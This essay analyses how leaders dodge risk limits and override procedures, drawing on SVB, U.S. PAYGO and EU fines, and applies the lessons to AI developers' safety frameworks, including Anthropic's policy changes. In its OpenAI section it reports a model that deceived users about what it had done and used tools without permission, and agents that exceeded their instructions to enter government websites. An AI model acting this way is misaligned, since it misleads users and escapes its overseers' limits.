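Even if a developer publishes every override, its leaders could release the model that scored 64% without recording an override. They would only have to change something the override procedure depends on, such as the scoring method or the limit. There are five main ways to do this.

| Route | With the 64% score | Trace in the records |
|---|---|---|
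| Change the model behind the indicator | A new scoring method gives the same model 52% | A technical memo, and no breach |
| Raise the limit | The limit becomes 70% | A new limit, and no breach |
| Reclassify the event | Leaders call the launch a "research preview", which the hold does not cover | A breach with no release |
| Delay the measurement | The team runs the test a week after launch | No score until it is too late |
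| Rewrite the rule | A breach now leads to a "review" and no longer to a hold | A breach with nothing to override |

JPMorgan changed how it measured risk by adopting a new value-at-risk model, and Credit Suisse did so by using a milder scenario. New Zealand's governments changed the rule, raising a limit when they renegotiated the inflation target. AI developers have rewritten their own safety policies. Any of these changes can be justified, which makes them harder to police than a plain violation.

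Changing the measure or the rule also benefits leaders more than an override does, because the change lasts. In the worked example with an override cost of 1.5, leaders feel an average loss of 0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × 1.9 = 2.83 per breach. If they abolished the hold, they would feel only 0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 1.48. This would reduce their total loss by 13.5 over ten breaches, so the one-off cost of changing the rule would have to be nine times the cost of an override to deter them.

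### Silicon Valley Bank's deposits

Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, and regulators protected its uninsured depositors. The bank took deposits mainly from technology companies and their investors. It tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 and put much of the new money into long-dated securities, which lose value when interest rates rise.

The bank measured this risk in two ways. One measure estimated how a change in rates would affect its interest income over the next year or so. The other estimated how the change would affect the *economic value of equity*, which is the present value of everything the bank owned minus the present value of everything it owed. The board's statement of risk appetite covered only the short-term measure. According to the *Executive Summary* of the Federal Reserve's April 2023 review, the bank had breached its limits on the long-term measure "on and off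 since 2017".

The Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas* reproduces the bank's own chart from the same review. The chart shows the bank over the limits for most of the period from September 2020 to October 2022. Managers reported the breaches to the board's risk committee, but the reviewers found no evidence that they told the full board. The bank's policy did not specify how to report a prolonged breach.

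In April 2022 the bank dealt with the breach by assuming that its customers would leave their deposits in place for longer. The effect of such a change follows from a standard approximation:

change in equity ≈ −(D₁A − D₂L) × change in rates

Here A is the value of the assets, L is the value of the deposits, and D₁ and D₂ are their durations, roughly the average number of years until the money is due. Suppose a bank has assets of 100 with a duration of four years and deposits of 90 with a duration of two, leaving equity of 10. If rates rise by one percentage point, the assets lose 4 in value and the deposit liability falls by 1.8, so equity falls by 2.2, or 22%. If analysts now assume a deposit duration of three years, the liability falls by 2.7 and equity falls by only 1.3, or 13%. The new assumption brings the bank back within a 15% limit without the bank selling any bonds.

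Silicon Valley Bank based its assumption on a consultant's study and some analysis of its own. The Federal Reserve called the change poorly supported, because many of the deposits were too new to have much history and rising rates tend to shorten the time that customers leave money untouched. Customers moved their money, and the bank was soon over its limits again. Meanwhile, it had removed the hedges that protected its income against rising rates.

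The bank treated a shortage of cash similarly. From July 2022 it had to hold enough liquid assets to survive 30 days of stress in its own test, and at the end of August it was about $18 billion short. Managers and supervisors both called this an "operational shortfall", on the grounds that the bank lacked arrangements for raising cash quickly. But the bank was apparently breaking a regulation. In October managers changed two sets of assumptions, which reduced the requirement by about $13 billion. The Federal Reserve could not establish their intent but concluded that changing assumptions was "not an appropriate way to restore compliance with limits".

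Supervisors knew about the October changes and planned to assess them in a 2023 review. They had also postponed an examination of the bank's interest rate risk to the third quarter of 2023 so they could review governance and liquidity first. The bank failed before they finished either. A late measurement can have the same effect as an evasion, even when nobody has a bad motive.

Bloomberg Law's *SVB’s 10-K omitted voluntary risk metric it had used for a decade* reports that Silicon Valley Bank left the economic value of equity out of its annual report without explanation two weeks before it collapsed. Keeping to the limit would probably have reduced the bank's losses on its securities, but depositors with large, uninsured balances might have withdrawn their money anyway.

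The case is more worrying for override design because the breaches had so little consequence. Managers changed the assumptions even though the Federal Reserve describes no forced sale or freeze on growth that they were trying to escape. Leaders facing a two-month hold on a valuable model would have a much stronger reason to do the same.

### Spending cuts that never came

The U.S. Congress has mostly changed the rule rather than the measure, unlike Silicon Valley Bank's managers. Under the Statutory Pay-As-You-Go Act of 2010, new laws on taxes and mandatory spending (spending that continues without a yearly vote) should not, taken together, increase the deficit. The president's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) records their estimated effects on two scorecards, one for five years and one for ten. The Congressional Research Service's *Budgetary Effects Excluded or Eliminated from the Statutory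 Pay-As-You-Go Scorecards* (2026) gives an example in which laws add $10 billion to deficits over five years and $40 billion over ten. OMB enters the yearly averages, $2 billion on the five-year scorecard and $4 billion on the ten-year one.

If either scorecard shows a net cost for the coming budget year when the congressional session ends, the president must order across-the-board cuts within 14 working days. This response, called *sequestration*, is automatic for the president, and the cuts must cover the larger of the two amounts. Social Security and Medicaid are exempt, and the cut to Medicare cannot exceed 4%.

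No president has ever had to order these cuts. Between 2010 and 2025 Congress kept all or part of the effects of 82 laws off the scorecards, and five other provisions wiped out balances that had already built up. (One of the five, in 2018, erased a net saving.) Together these removed about $12 trillion from the five-year scorecard. The Congressional Research Service's *Statutory PAYGO and Budget Reconciliation Legislation* (2026) sets out the recent steps:

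| Date | Action by Congress |
|---|---|
| December 2021 | Moves the costs on the 2022 scorecards to 2023 |
| December 2022 | Moves the costs for 2023 and 2024 to 2025 |
| December 2024 | Sets both scorecards to zero |
| November 2025 | Sets both scorecards to zero again |
| Early 2026 | Keeps parts of a large spending law off the scorecards |

The balance that Congress erased in November 2025 came mainly from that July's tax and spending law. OMB's *2025 Statutory Pay-As-You-Go Act Annual Report* (2026) puts it at $529 billion a year on the five-year scorecard. OMB's *Statutory Estimates of Pay-As-You-Go Legislation* (2026), published in June, still shows both scorecards at zero, but it lists only one law, so it is little guide to how the 2026 session will end.

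The Act already lets Congress override it by designating a provision as an emergency, which keeps the provision's cost off the scorecards. Up to 2025, Congress used this designation to keep about $2.1 trillion off the five-year scorecard, mostly during the pandemic. It removed $4.7 trillion by writing into a new law that the scorecards would not count it. In 2025 it made no emergency designations and instead erased the balance, which did not require members to argue that there was an emergency.

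A supermajority requirement did not prevent this. The Senate can pass some budget laws by a simple majority under a procedure called reconciliation, but adding an exclusion from the scorecards could require 60 of its 100 votes. Congress therefore puts the exclusion in another bill. In 2017 it passed that bill on the same day as a large tax cut, and in 2025 it used the bill that reopened the government after a shutdown. Senators who had opposed the tax cut could hardly block the exclusion, because that would have meant keeping the government closed and letting Medicare be cut.

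The size of the threatened cuts probably made them less credible. CBO (2025), the budget office that serves Congress, estimated that the July law would require $415 billion of cuts in 2026, including $45 billion from Medicare. The Committee for Responsible Federal Budget's *OMB Confirms Congressional Punt on PAYGO* estimated actual cuts of up to $200 billion. The Congressional Research Service's *The Annual Mandatory Spending Sequester Through FY2033* cites one OMB estimate that a separate sequester, which takes effect every year, cuts about $38 billion. That sequester runs on a schedule and isn't triggered by a breach, so the comparison is loose, but a smaller cut seems easier to leave in place.

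The Committee proposes a stricter rule under which Congress would have to save two dollars for every dollar it adds. This could make things worse, because members would have even more reason to cancel larger cuts. The existing Act may have kept some expensive bills from reaching a vote, which the scorecards would not show. But the cuts never happened for the laws that Congress did pass.

### A fine of zero

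The European Union tried to make its deficit limit harder to escape by changing how ministers vote. A member state is expected to keep its deficit below 3% of GDP, and the Council of member states' ministers can eventually fine a euro country that fails to correct an excess. Ministers have a reason to be lenient with each other, because their own country could be the next to exceed the limit.

A 2011 regulation therefore introduced *reverse majority voting* for these fines. Ordinarily, ministers would have to approve a fine by a qualified majority, a large majority that takes account of population. Under reverse voting, a fine recommended by the European Commission, the EU's executive body, stands unless a qualified majority of the voting ministers rejects it within ten days. The fine stays in place if the Council is divided or does not act.

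On 12 July 2016 the Council found that neither Portugal nor Spain had taken effective action on its deficit. This gave the Commission 20 days to recommend fines of 0.2% of GDP, and the two countries ten days to ask for a reduction, according to European Sources Online's *Excessive deficit procedure* (2016). On 27 July the Commission recommended that the Council cancel the fines, as the rules allowed. The European Commission's *Stability and Growth Pact* (2016) reports that the ministers followed its recommendations in full. The formal decision for Portugal is still titled a decision "on imposing a fine" (Council of the European Union's *Council Implementing Decision (EU) 2017/2350* (2017)).

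The Commission recommended a fine of zero, so no minister had to gather votes against a fine. Reverse voting now favored the zero fine, since anyone who wanted a higher one would have needed a qualified majority to change the recommendation. Discretion had moved from the Council's vote to the Commission's choice of what to recommend.

The Council of the European Union had used discretion even earlier, when it extended Spain's deadline for correcting its deficit three times, first to 2013, then to 2014 and finally to 2016. Each time it found that Spain had acted but that unexpected economic events had damaged its finances. Those were reasonable grounds during a deep recession, but each extension also delayed the point at which Spain could be fined.

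The cancellation was itself a public override, made under a power in the rules. It shows where to look for pressure in a similar design. If an AI developer's hold stands unless two-thirds of the board votes against it, but the head of security must first recommend it, executives will focus their pressure on the head of security.

### Three countermeasures

One response is to count any change to a limit or model soon after a breach as an override, requiring the same written reasons, approval and expiry date. This would have applied to Silicon Valley Bank's two changes of assumptions and to JPMorgan's new model. The expiry date matters because it removes the permanence that made a rule change worth 13.5 in the example above.

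The word "soon" is the rule's weak point. A 90-day window would not have covered New Zealand's widening of its inflation target, which came more than a year after inflation first exceeded the ceiling. Silicon Valley Bank had been in and out of breach for five years, so the window should stay open until the breach has ended and for some time afterwards. Congress usually acts before the breach becomes official, because OMB closes the scorecards only after the session. A developer that sees a score of 57% halfway through training could likewise raise its 60% limit before reaching it. The rule should therefore also cover changes made when the indicator is close to its limit.

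Running the old and new models in parallel handles early changes better because it doesn't depend on the date. If the old scoring method gives 64% and the new one 52%, the hold applies until both are below 60% or leaders obtain an override. At Silicon Valley Bank, the old deposit assumption would have kept the breach visible through the summer of 2022. But deposits were becoming less stable, so the old assumption was probably too optimistic as well, and running two models in parallel doesn't reveal an error they share.

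By official estimates, the American tax law of July 2025 would increase the deficit between 2025 and 2034 by $3.4 trillion if earlier tax cuts were assumed to expire, or reduce it by $366 billion if they were assumed to continue. The administration preferred the second assumption, and OMB used it to publish its own estimate of a $1.4 trillion saving. But the Act prescribed the first assumption for the scorecards, so OMB recorded a large cost there, which Congress then erased. Parallel running can protect a measure only if the same leaders cannot cancel the consequence.

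This is the case for having a different body decide on changes, but separation is not enough. The European Commission was separate from the Council and recommended zero. According to the Federal Reserve, Silicon Valley Bank's financial risk group collaborated with the business more than it challenged it. The bank's supervisors were fully independent of the bank, yet they let the October assumptions take effect and planned to check them months later.

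The last of these failures has a fairly simple remedy, which is to keep the old scoring method in force until the other body approves a new one. A slow review would then delay the new method but not the hold. The body would also need authority over what counts as a release and when tests take place. Otherwise, leaders could still relabel a launch as a preview or test the model only after launch. A developer could also count a missed test as a breach, so that it would gain no more from testing late than a U.S. bank gains from filing late.

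If a company's founder controls the board, there may be no internal body that can block a change to the rule, just as nobody in Washington can stop Congress from changing its own law. An outside party would then have to hold the company to the old rule, for example through a customer contract or a regulator's condition.

### When the limit is wrong

All of this makes limits harder to change, and some of them need changing. Silicon Valley Bank apparently had not reviewed its interest rate limits since at least 2018, before it tripled in size. New Zealand's original target range turned out to be too narrow. A hacking test no longer measures hacking ability once the answers leak, and a limit of 60% may make little sense after the developer has built much better protections. Even the dispute over the American tax law involved the real question of whether extending a tax cut is a new cost. If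 a developer can't correct a bad limit, its staff will stop taking breaches seriously, as Credit Suisse's staff did when they lost faith in a measure.

A bad limit is a reason to override the hold on this model, and the procedure for that already exists. If the test answers have leaked, the executive can say so in writing, the reviewer can check with fresh tasks, and the release can go ahead. The developer can then change the test for later models. Separating the two decisions means nobody has to redesign a safety test in the ten days before a launch. The NRC separates these decisions in the same way for nuclear plants with recurring problems.

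Reviewing limits on fixed dates would also help. A developer that reviews its limits every six months will sometimes do so when no model is near them, and people will find it easier to agree on a sensible number when they don't yet know whose launch it will stop. Between reviews, the developer could tighten a limit at once but loosen it only for models whose training has not begun. The drawback is that a badly wrong limit would force leaders to seek several overrides before the next review. AI models are improving so quickly that six months may already be too long, and a developer might reasonably choose three.

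It should also record whether each change made the test or limit stricter or looser. An honest search for the right limit, or the right assumption about a bank's deposits, should sometimes produce a stricter answer. If a developer has revised its tests and limits eight times and every revision let a waiting model through, the board should doubt the memos justifying the revisions, even if each one is persuasive on its own.

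## Overrides in the safety frameworks of AI developers

Most limits on AI models come from *safety frameworks*, policies that developers write for themselves. A framework describes how the company looks for dangerous capabilities and what it will do if it finds them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared the frameworks of the twelve companies that had published one by then. The frameworks typically set thresholds and describe when the company might pause, but they often don't make clear who makes the final decision.

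The thresholds are mostly descriptions rather than numbers. For example, a company might promise to act when a model could significantly help an amateur build a biological weapon. A 64% score on a test would then be one piece of evidence, and somebody would have to judge whether the model fitted the description. Leaders who don't want a hold can therefore avoid one by deciding there was no breach.

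### What Anthropic must do

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as the current version on 2 December. Its four thresholds cover help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, help with new kinds, AI systems in a position to sabotage important work, and the automation of research. None is specifically about hacking, so the model in the running example might not cross any.

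For each threshold, Anthropic lists what it plans to do itself and the much stricter measures it recommends for the whole industry. When a model could replace the rare experts needed to design a new biological weapon, Anthropic plans to extend its existing protections to more kinds of use and to advise policymakers. It recommends that developers make a strong argument that even well-funded attackers would be unlikely to get round the safeguards or misuse a stolen copy of the model. Anthropic "cannot commit to following [the recommendations] unilaterally", so it doesn't have to hold back a model that crosses the threshold until it meets them.

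Instead, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months explaining whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. The chief executive and the *responsible scaling officer*, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, approve the report and decide what to develop and release. They then send the report to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body set up to help keep the company to its public mission.

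The policy has a stronger check for cases where Anthropic might justify going ahead partly on the grounds that rivals' models already pose similar risks, so its own model adds little. If this argument plays "a major role" in the decision, the board and the trust must both explicitly approve the report. The report must also compare Anthropic's models and protections with those of its competitors, and describe what the company has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. This provision includes the written reasons, second party and disclosure that an override needs. But the executives who would otherwise approve the report alone are also best placed to decide whether the argument about rivals played a major role.

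Anthropic also promises to delay development or release in two situations. The first is when it has built or is about to build a model that crosses the research threshold, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon do the same. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for its safety, and Anthropic has not yet made an equally strong case for its own. Both promises put the burden of proof on whoever wants a delay, so Anthropic may continue if the evidence about competitors is unclear, as it usually will be.

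For smaller departures, the policy works much like comply or explain. Anthropic will either keep to the protections described in its last Risk Report or "track and report noteworthy changes and deviations", generally in a later report. A reader could learn of a departure up to six months after it began. Roughly once a year, a third party checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether its decisions were sound.

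### Other developers' defaults

OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* comes closer to requiring a hold. If a model reaches "High" capability in biology and chemistry, in hacking or in AI self-improvement, OpenAI must have safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm before it releases the model. At "Critical" capability, it must also have them during development. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of staff, reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, but the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision, which the board can reverse.

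If the 64% score amounted to High capability, OpenAI would by default hold the model until the protections were ready. But a chief executive who wanted to release it early could do so without an override, by finding that the existing safeguards were sufficient. On record, the company would then have followed its own rule.

The same edition also lets OpenAI lower its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Before doing so, OpenAI would have to confirm that the risks had really changed, conclude that lower requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and acknowledge the change publicly. This is an override with reasons and disclosure. It has no expiry date, although a rival might withdraw its system or fix it a month later. (OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026.)

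Companies revise these documents often, so the table gives the edition for each.

| Developer and edition | Consequence of a crossed threshold | Who decides | Conditions on going ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Planned protections and a published analysis, with a delay only in two situations that depend on competitors | Chief executive and responsible scaling officer | Public reasons, and approval by the board and the trust if the case rests largely on rivals' risks |
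| OpenAI, April 2025 | No release at High capability, and no unprotected development at Critical, without sufficient safeguards | Chief executive or a delegate, whom the board can reverse | Advice from an internal group, and public acknowledgement if OpenAI lowers its requirements because of a rival |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | No general release until the company accepts a written case that the model is safe | A corporate governance body | The written safety case |
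| Microsoft, February 2025 | A pause if Microsoft cannot sufficiently reduce the risk | Executive officers or their delegates | A written assessment and recommendation |
| Meta, February 2025 | No release at high risk, and a stop to development at critical risk | Senior managers | No separate procedure for exceptions |

As written, the four older documents have firmer defaults than Anthropic's. But in each of them, the company's own managers decide whether the safeguards are good enough, so they can lift the hold without calling it an override. None of the five documents sets an expiry date for an exception. Anthropic's comes closest, because it requires the company to reassess its models every few months.

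### Scoring the frameworks

Stelling and colleagues examined how much the twelve frameworks commit companies to do. They divided good practice into 65 weighted criteria on identifying, analysing and treating risks, and on governing that process. For each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion, they recorded a score, the relevant passages, their reasoning and a suggested improvement.

Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere lowest, with 8%. The median was 18%. The researchers calculated an overall "peer ceiling" of 51%, the score a company would get if it copied the best existing practice on every criterion.

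| Area | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 28% |

Override procedures belong mainly to risk governance, which has by far the largest gap between the industry's combined practices and those of the typical company. Companies have collectively documented most of what good governance needs, but the typical company has adopted about a quarter of those practices. Even the best documented practices in risk analysis fall well short, which is easier to excuse because nobody yet knows how to measure some of the risks. Companies could appoint a risk officer or involve their auditors without better science, but only Anthropic documented a position similar to an executive risk officer, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit.

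Stelling and colleagues found that most companies used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps such as pausing development, and that some had weakened their commitments over time without clear justification. Without a log of changes and the reasons for them, an outsider can't easily tell whether a company has learned something or merely lowered its standards.

The scores measure what companies wrote, which may be better or worse than what they do, and they depend more on whether a commitment exists than on how good it is. The researchers, all then at SaferAI, based the criteria on the risk management framework by Campos and colleagues, three of whom also worked on this study. Another group might have chosen different criteria and produced a different ranking. Anthropic's 34% predates the 2026 rewrite of its policy, which changed the policy's most important commitment.

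### Anthropic drops its commitment to pause

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the policy defined capability levels and the protections each would require, and committed Anthropic to pausing if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks acceptable.

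On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced this with version 3.0, which made the pause depend on what other companies did. Anthropic (2026) said the rewrite would keep what had worked and improve the rest. Its main argument, which remains in the current version, is that the danger to the world depends on all developers together. If one careful company stopped while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models.

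Anthropic also thought its lists of required controls had become too rigid. Under the old design, it had to decide years in advance which protections a future model would need. It now prefers to describe the argument a developer should be able to make and leave open how the developer makes it.

The strongest criticism concerns what the old policy led people to believe. In a discussion on the forum LessWrong, *responsible scaling policy v3*, one commenter wrote that "the change from an unconditional to a conditional policy is of course massive" and argued that if Anthropic had always meant to pause only when others made equivalent commitments, it could have written that in the policy. Employees, customers and regulators may have trusted the company because of a promise it later withdrew. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in November 2026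 a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. The Next Web reported that the organisers cited the February decision among their reasons.

Anthropic's 2023 policy already included an override, so the company did not need to abolish the pause to set it aside in an emergency. It could loosen its restrictions if, for example, a rogue state was building AI recklessly, but it would have had to consult governments and make its case in public as far as possible. The pause would still have applied to later models.

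Anthropic said the situation it feared had "not yet arisen" when it changed the rule, but one of its thresholds was getting close. The version history kept by Anthropic (2026) shows that on 10 February, two weeks before the rewrite, the company announced that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not cross a threshold for automating AI research. It added that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. If the rules had treated changes made near a limit as overrides, the rewrite would have counted as an override.

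The timing fits equally well whether the company was avoiding a limit or had found, as the limit approached, that it could not measure the limit. Using the policy's changelog to compare the direction of its changes gives a broader view.

| Date | Stricter | Looser |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | New threshold for AI research | A threshold for AI that can copy itself no longer raises safety standards automatically, and full assessments may be six months apart instead of three |
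| March 2025 | New threshold for weapons development by state programmes | No commitment to define tests for the next level in advance |
| May 2025 | | The security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders |
| February 2026 | Regular Risk Reports, with outside review in some cases | No unilateral commitment to pause |
| April 2026 | The trust may request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers | |
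| July 2026 | Anthropic must disclose that it has made redactions | Full reports go to at least 200 employees instead of all regular-clearance staff |

Some changes made the policy stricter and others made it looser, which is some evidence of good faith. In 2026, however, the stricter changes in the table mostly concerned what Anthropic must report and who may review it, while the largest loosening concerned what Anthropic must do after crossing a threshold. Outsiders can now learn more about Anthropic's risks than they could under the old policy, but they have less reason to expect Anthropic to respond to those risks in a particular way.

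Anthropic's board approves changes to the policy after consulting the trust. The company can publish a change on the day it takes effect, so outsiders may have no chance to object beforehand. It would be a small step to require, say, sixty days' notice for any change that loosens a consequence, with an exception for emergencies.

### A threshold crossed in November

Anthropic's threshold for automated research soon tested the new policy. A company crosses it if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI could dramatically speed up AI progress. For the second condition, Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the baseline rate, automated research must plausibly account for a substantial part of the increase, and the trend must seem likely to lead to further acceleration.

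"Twice the rate" means two years of ordinary progress in one. Suppose developers normally triple both the computing power they use and the efficiency of their methods each year, which together are equivalent to a ninefold increase in computing power. A company progressing at twice that rate would achieve the equivalent of roughly an 81-fold increase (9 × 9) in one year.

Deciding how much of the increase is due to AI is harder, because companies also hire more people and buy more chips. Anthropic revised its wording in April and July 2026 and acknowledged that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". In July it clarified that it would not count the threshold as crossed if other factors slowed research by as much as AI sped it up.

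METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, then reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the models Anthropic had on 15 July. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low, but considered it plausible that they had crossed the threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). Anthropic's public report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in the private version, which it had seen. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not yet crossed the threshold.

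On 10 November Anthropic disclosed that it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what its current models had shown. The disclosure appeared in an amended filing for its stock market launch, and Zinner found no separate announcement. Securities law probably contributed to the disclosure, because a company selling shares has legal reasons to tell investors about important risks. Anthropic's safety policy would also have led to a public account, but perhaps not until the next report.

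Judging by expected progress can give earlier warning than waiting for test results. Anthropic noted in the filing that much of its evidence came from lagging indicators, and in an earlier version it admitted that it had failed to notice an acceleration until afterward. Bank regulators had the same difficulty with capital ratios. But outsiders can't check a forecast without seeing the evidence behind it, and Anthropic had redacted some of its forecasts for future models on the grounds that they could help competitors.

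The determination did not lead to a hold. The policy commits Anthropic to ambitious security research, detailed logging of its AI development, and closer testing of its models' behaviour. The company said in the filing that it was still "evaluating the implications". Its promise to delay if it had a clear lead probably did not apply, since its chief executive, Dario Amodei, believes the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

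Twenty days later Amodei announced a delay anyway. Anthropic would postpone the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to make the model harder to steal and to improve its *alignment*, meaning how well it acts as people intend. Amodei said that no security incident had caused the decision, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. None of the reports ties the delay to the threshold. Nolan reports that the company was also moving more than 100 additional employees from building models to safety and security work.

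Leaders chose the delay at their own discretion, and it may do more for safety than a formal procedure would have. But nobody outside the company could have predicted it from the policy, and nobody could have insisted on it. Anthropic will extend the delay if its own leaders aren't satisfied with its progress by January.

Investors did not seem to mind the delay. The shares rose 15.9% on the day, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Other news may have contributed, and one day's trading is weak evidence, but the rise is relevant to executives who expect the market to punish every delay.

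Anthropic also announced that after training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model in research to improve the next one. This is much closer to a default, because the wait begins without anyone having to prove danger. The company calls this an experiment, which would be more informative if Anthropic published whether anyone may shorten the wait, on what grounds, and how often that happens.

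### OpenAI shelves a model

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but confirmed on 28 September that it would not. The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help, but researchers had raised concerns during internal testing.

*OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the model was worse than its predecessor in two ways. It was more deceptive, and did not always tell users truthfully what it had and had not done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even where that might be unsafe. Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Instead of releasing it, OpenAI decided to work on making later models safer, and it released GPT-6.2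 Astra in November.

The company had paused training of its most advanced models the week before, after disclosing that some of its AI agents had exceeded their instructions and entered government websites without authorisation. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that training would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". That condition is stricter in form than a fixed delay, which would end whether or not the safeguards had been built.

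OpenAI's decision to shelve its Astra model is good evidence that leaders with discretion sometimes stop a launch. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, notes that the company had praised Astra as state of the art in several fields, so the decision must have been uncomfortable. The problem, deception, also fell outside the three kinds of capability that trigger a hold in the 2025 edition of OpenAI's framework. A company that followed only those triggers might have released a deceptive model because its hacking ability had not also improved.

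However, the circumstances made caution easier than usual. OpenAI expected its next models to be even more capable, so shelving this one meant giving up only a few weeks of sales. The public already knew that OpenAI's agents had misbehaved. AI executives were also due to meet President Trump the next day, when another scandal would have been particularly awkward.

In the worked example, leaders continued in the harmful case because a pause felt like a loss of 5 and continuing felt like a loss of 4. If a replacement model were nearly ready, a pause might feel like a loss of only 3. Leaders would then pause in the harmful case even without an override cost, and would still continue in the benign case. Discretion leads to the right choice in both cases when the losses happen to be these sizes. The Astra decision doesn't show what OpenAI would do if it had no replacement for a model and a rival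 had overtaken it a month earlier.

Outsiders also learn about these decisions selectively. A company has much more reason to confirm that it held back a model for safety than to announce that another model barely passed. OpenAI had not published a number for "the bar" that would let anyone check how far GPT-6.1 Astra fell short, or whether earlier models had met it.

The decision does suggest a rule that a developer could write down. Jain compared the model with its predecessor, which is easier than deciding how much deception is acceptable. A developer could hold back any model that does clearly worse than the last one on tests of honesty or of staying within its instructions, and let leaders override the hold if they state a reason. It would also need to compare each new model with the best earlier result, or standards could slip gradually without anyone noticing.

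### What outside rules add

The first laws on safety frameworks let companies decide much of what their frameworks contain. The laws mainly add disclosure requirements and some consequences for companies that don't follow their own frameworks.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that also covers models they use internally. A developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, so the law would require written reasons for a rewrite like Anthropic's. A developer that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, though Stelling and colleagues point out that it is unclear what counts as a violation.

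A fine of that size would hardly affect a launch worth billions. A finding that the company broke its own safety policy might still matter, because it would damage the company's reputation and help anyone suing it. But the law also gives developers a reason to promise less, since they can avoid violations by writing a framework with few firm commitments. Some American companies complied with the rules on ethics waivers in a similar way, by adopting codes too weak to need waiving.

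New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, takes a similar approach. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Developers will have 72 hours to report serious safety incidents. An override is not necessarily a safety incident, so a developer could release the 64% model early and would not have to report it under that rule unless something went wrong.

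The European Union goes further with its AI Act, which imposes duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. A company can show that it complies by signing a *Code of Practice*. Signatories give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office, along with a record of what they changed and why. They also agree to proceed with a model only if its risks are acceptable under criteria they defined beforehand, and they must justify that conclusion in a report to the office. The Act allows fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, which could be hundreds of times larger than California's.

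This gives Europe a regulator, the AI Office, that can read the full file and compare one company's departures with another's. The developer still decides whether the risk is acceptable and doesn't need the AI Office's agreement before the release, though the AI Office can challenge the decision afterwards.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026, may eventually strengthen controls inside the companies. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and Reuters reported on 3 December that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of 2026. The effect on overrides will depend partly on whether the standards protect safety teams from executives whose requests they may have to refuse, and whether auditors can see decisions that the company never labelled as exceptions.

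| Rule | What it adds for a departure | Who can stop the release beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | Published reasons for changing a framework, and fines for violating it | Nobody outside the company |
| RAISE Act, New York | Incident reports within 72 hours, and fines | Nobody outside the company |
| Code of Practice, EU | Changes and justifications go to a regulator | No prior approval, though the regulator can intervene |
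| White House accord | Auditors, safety teams and standards for internal controls | Depends on standards not yet due |

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, proposes legislation that would include mandatory risk assessments, independent testing and evaluators working inside each company. According to ABC News, Amodei also wants the law to block the training or release of models that cross certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Anthropic's policy used to impose roughly this consequence on Anthropic alone.

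### The case for discretion

Amodei's position is consistent. He regards a halt by everyone as "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first, but he thinks companies could slow down together if the law required it. A company that slows down alone bears the whole burden, while its rivals get much of the benefit.

If the leading companies are three months apart, a six-week delay uses up about half of a company's lead, and Anthropic's 14-day wait uses up about a sixth. Amodei would like the law to require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model can help develop the next one. That would use up two thirds of the lead or all of it, which helps explain why he wants competitors to face the longer wait too.

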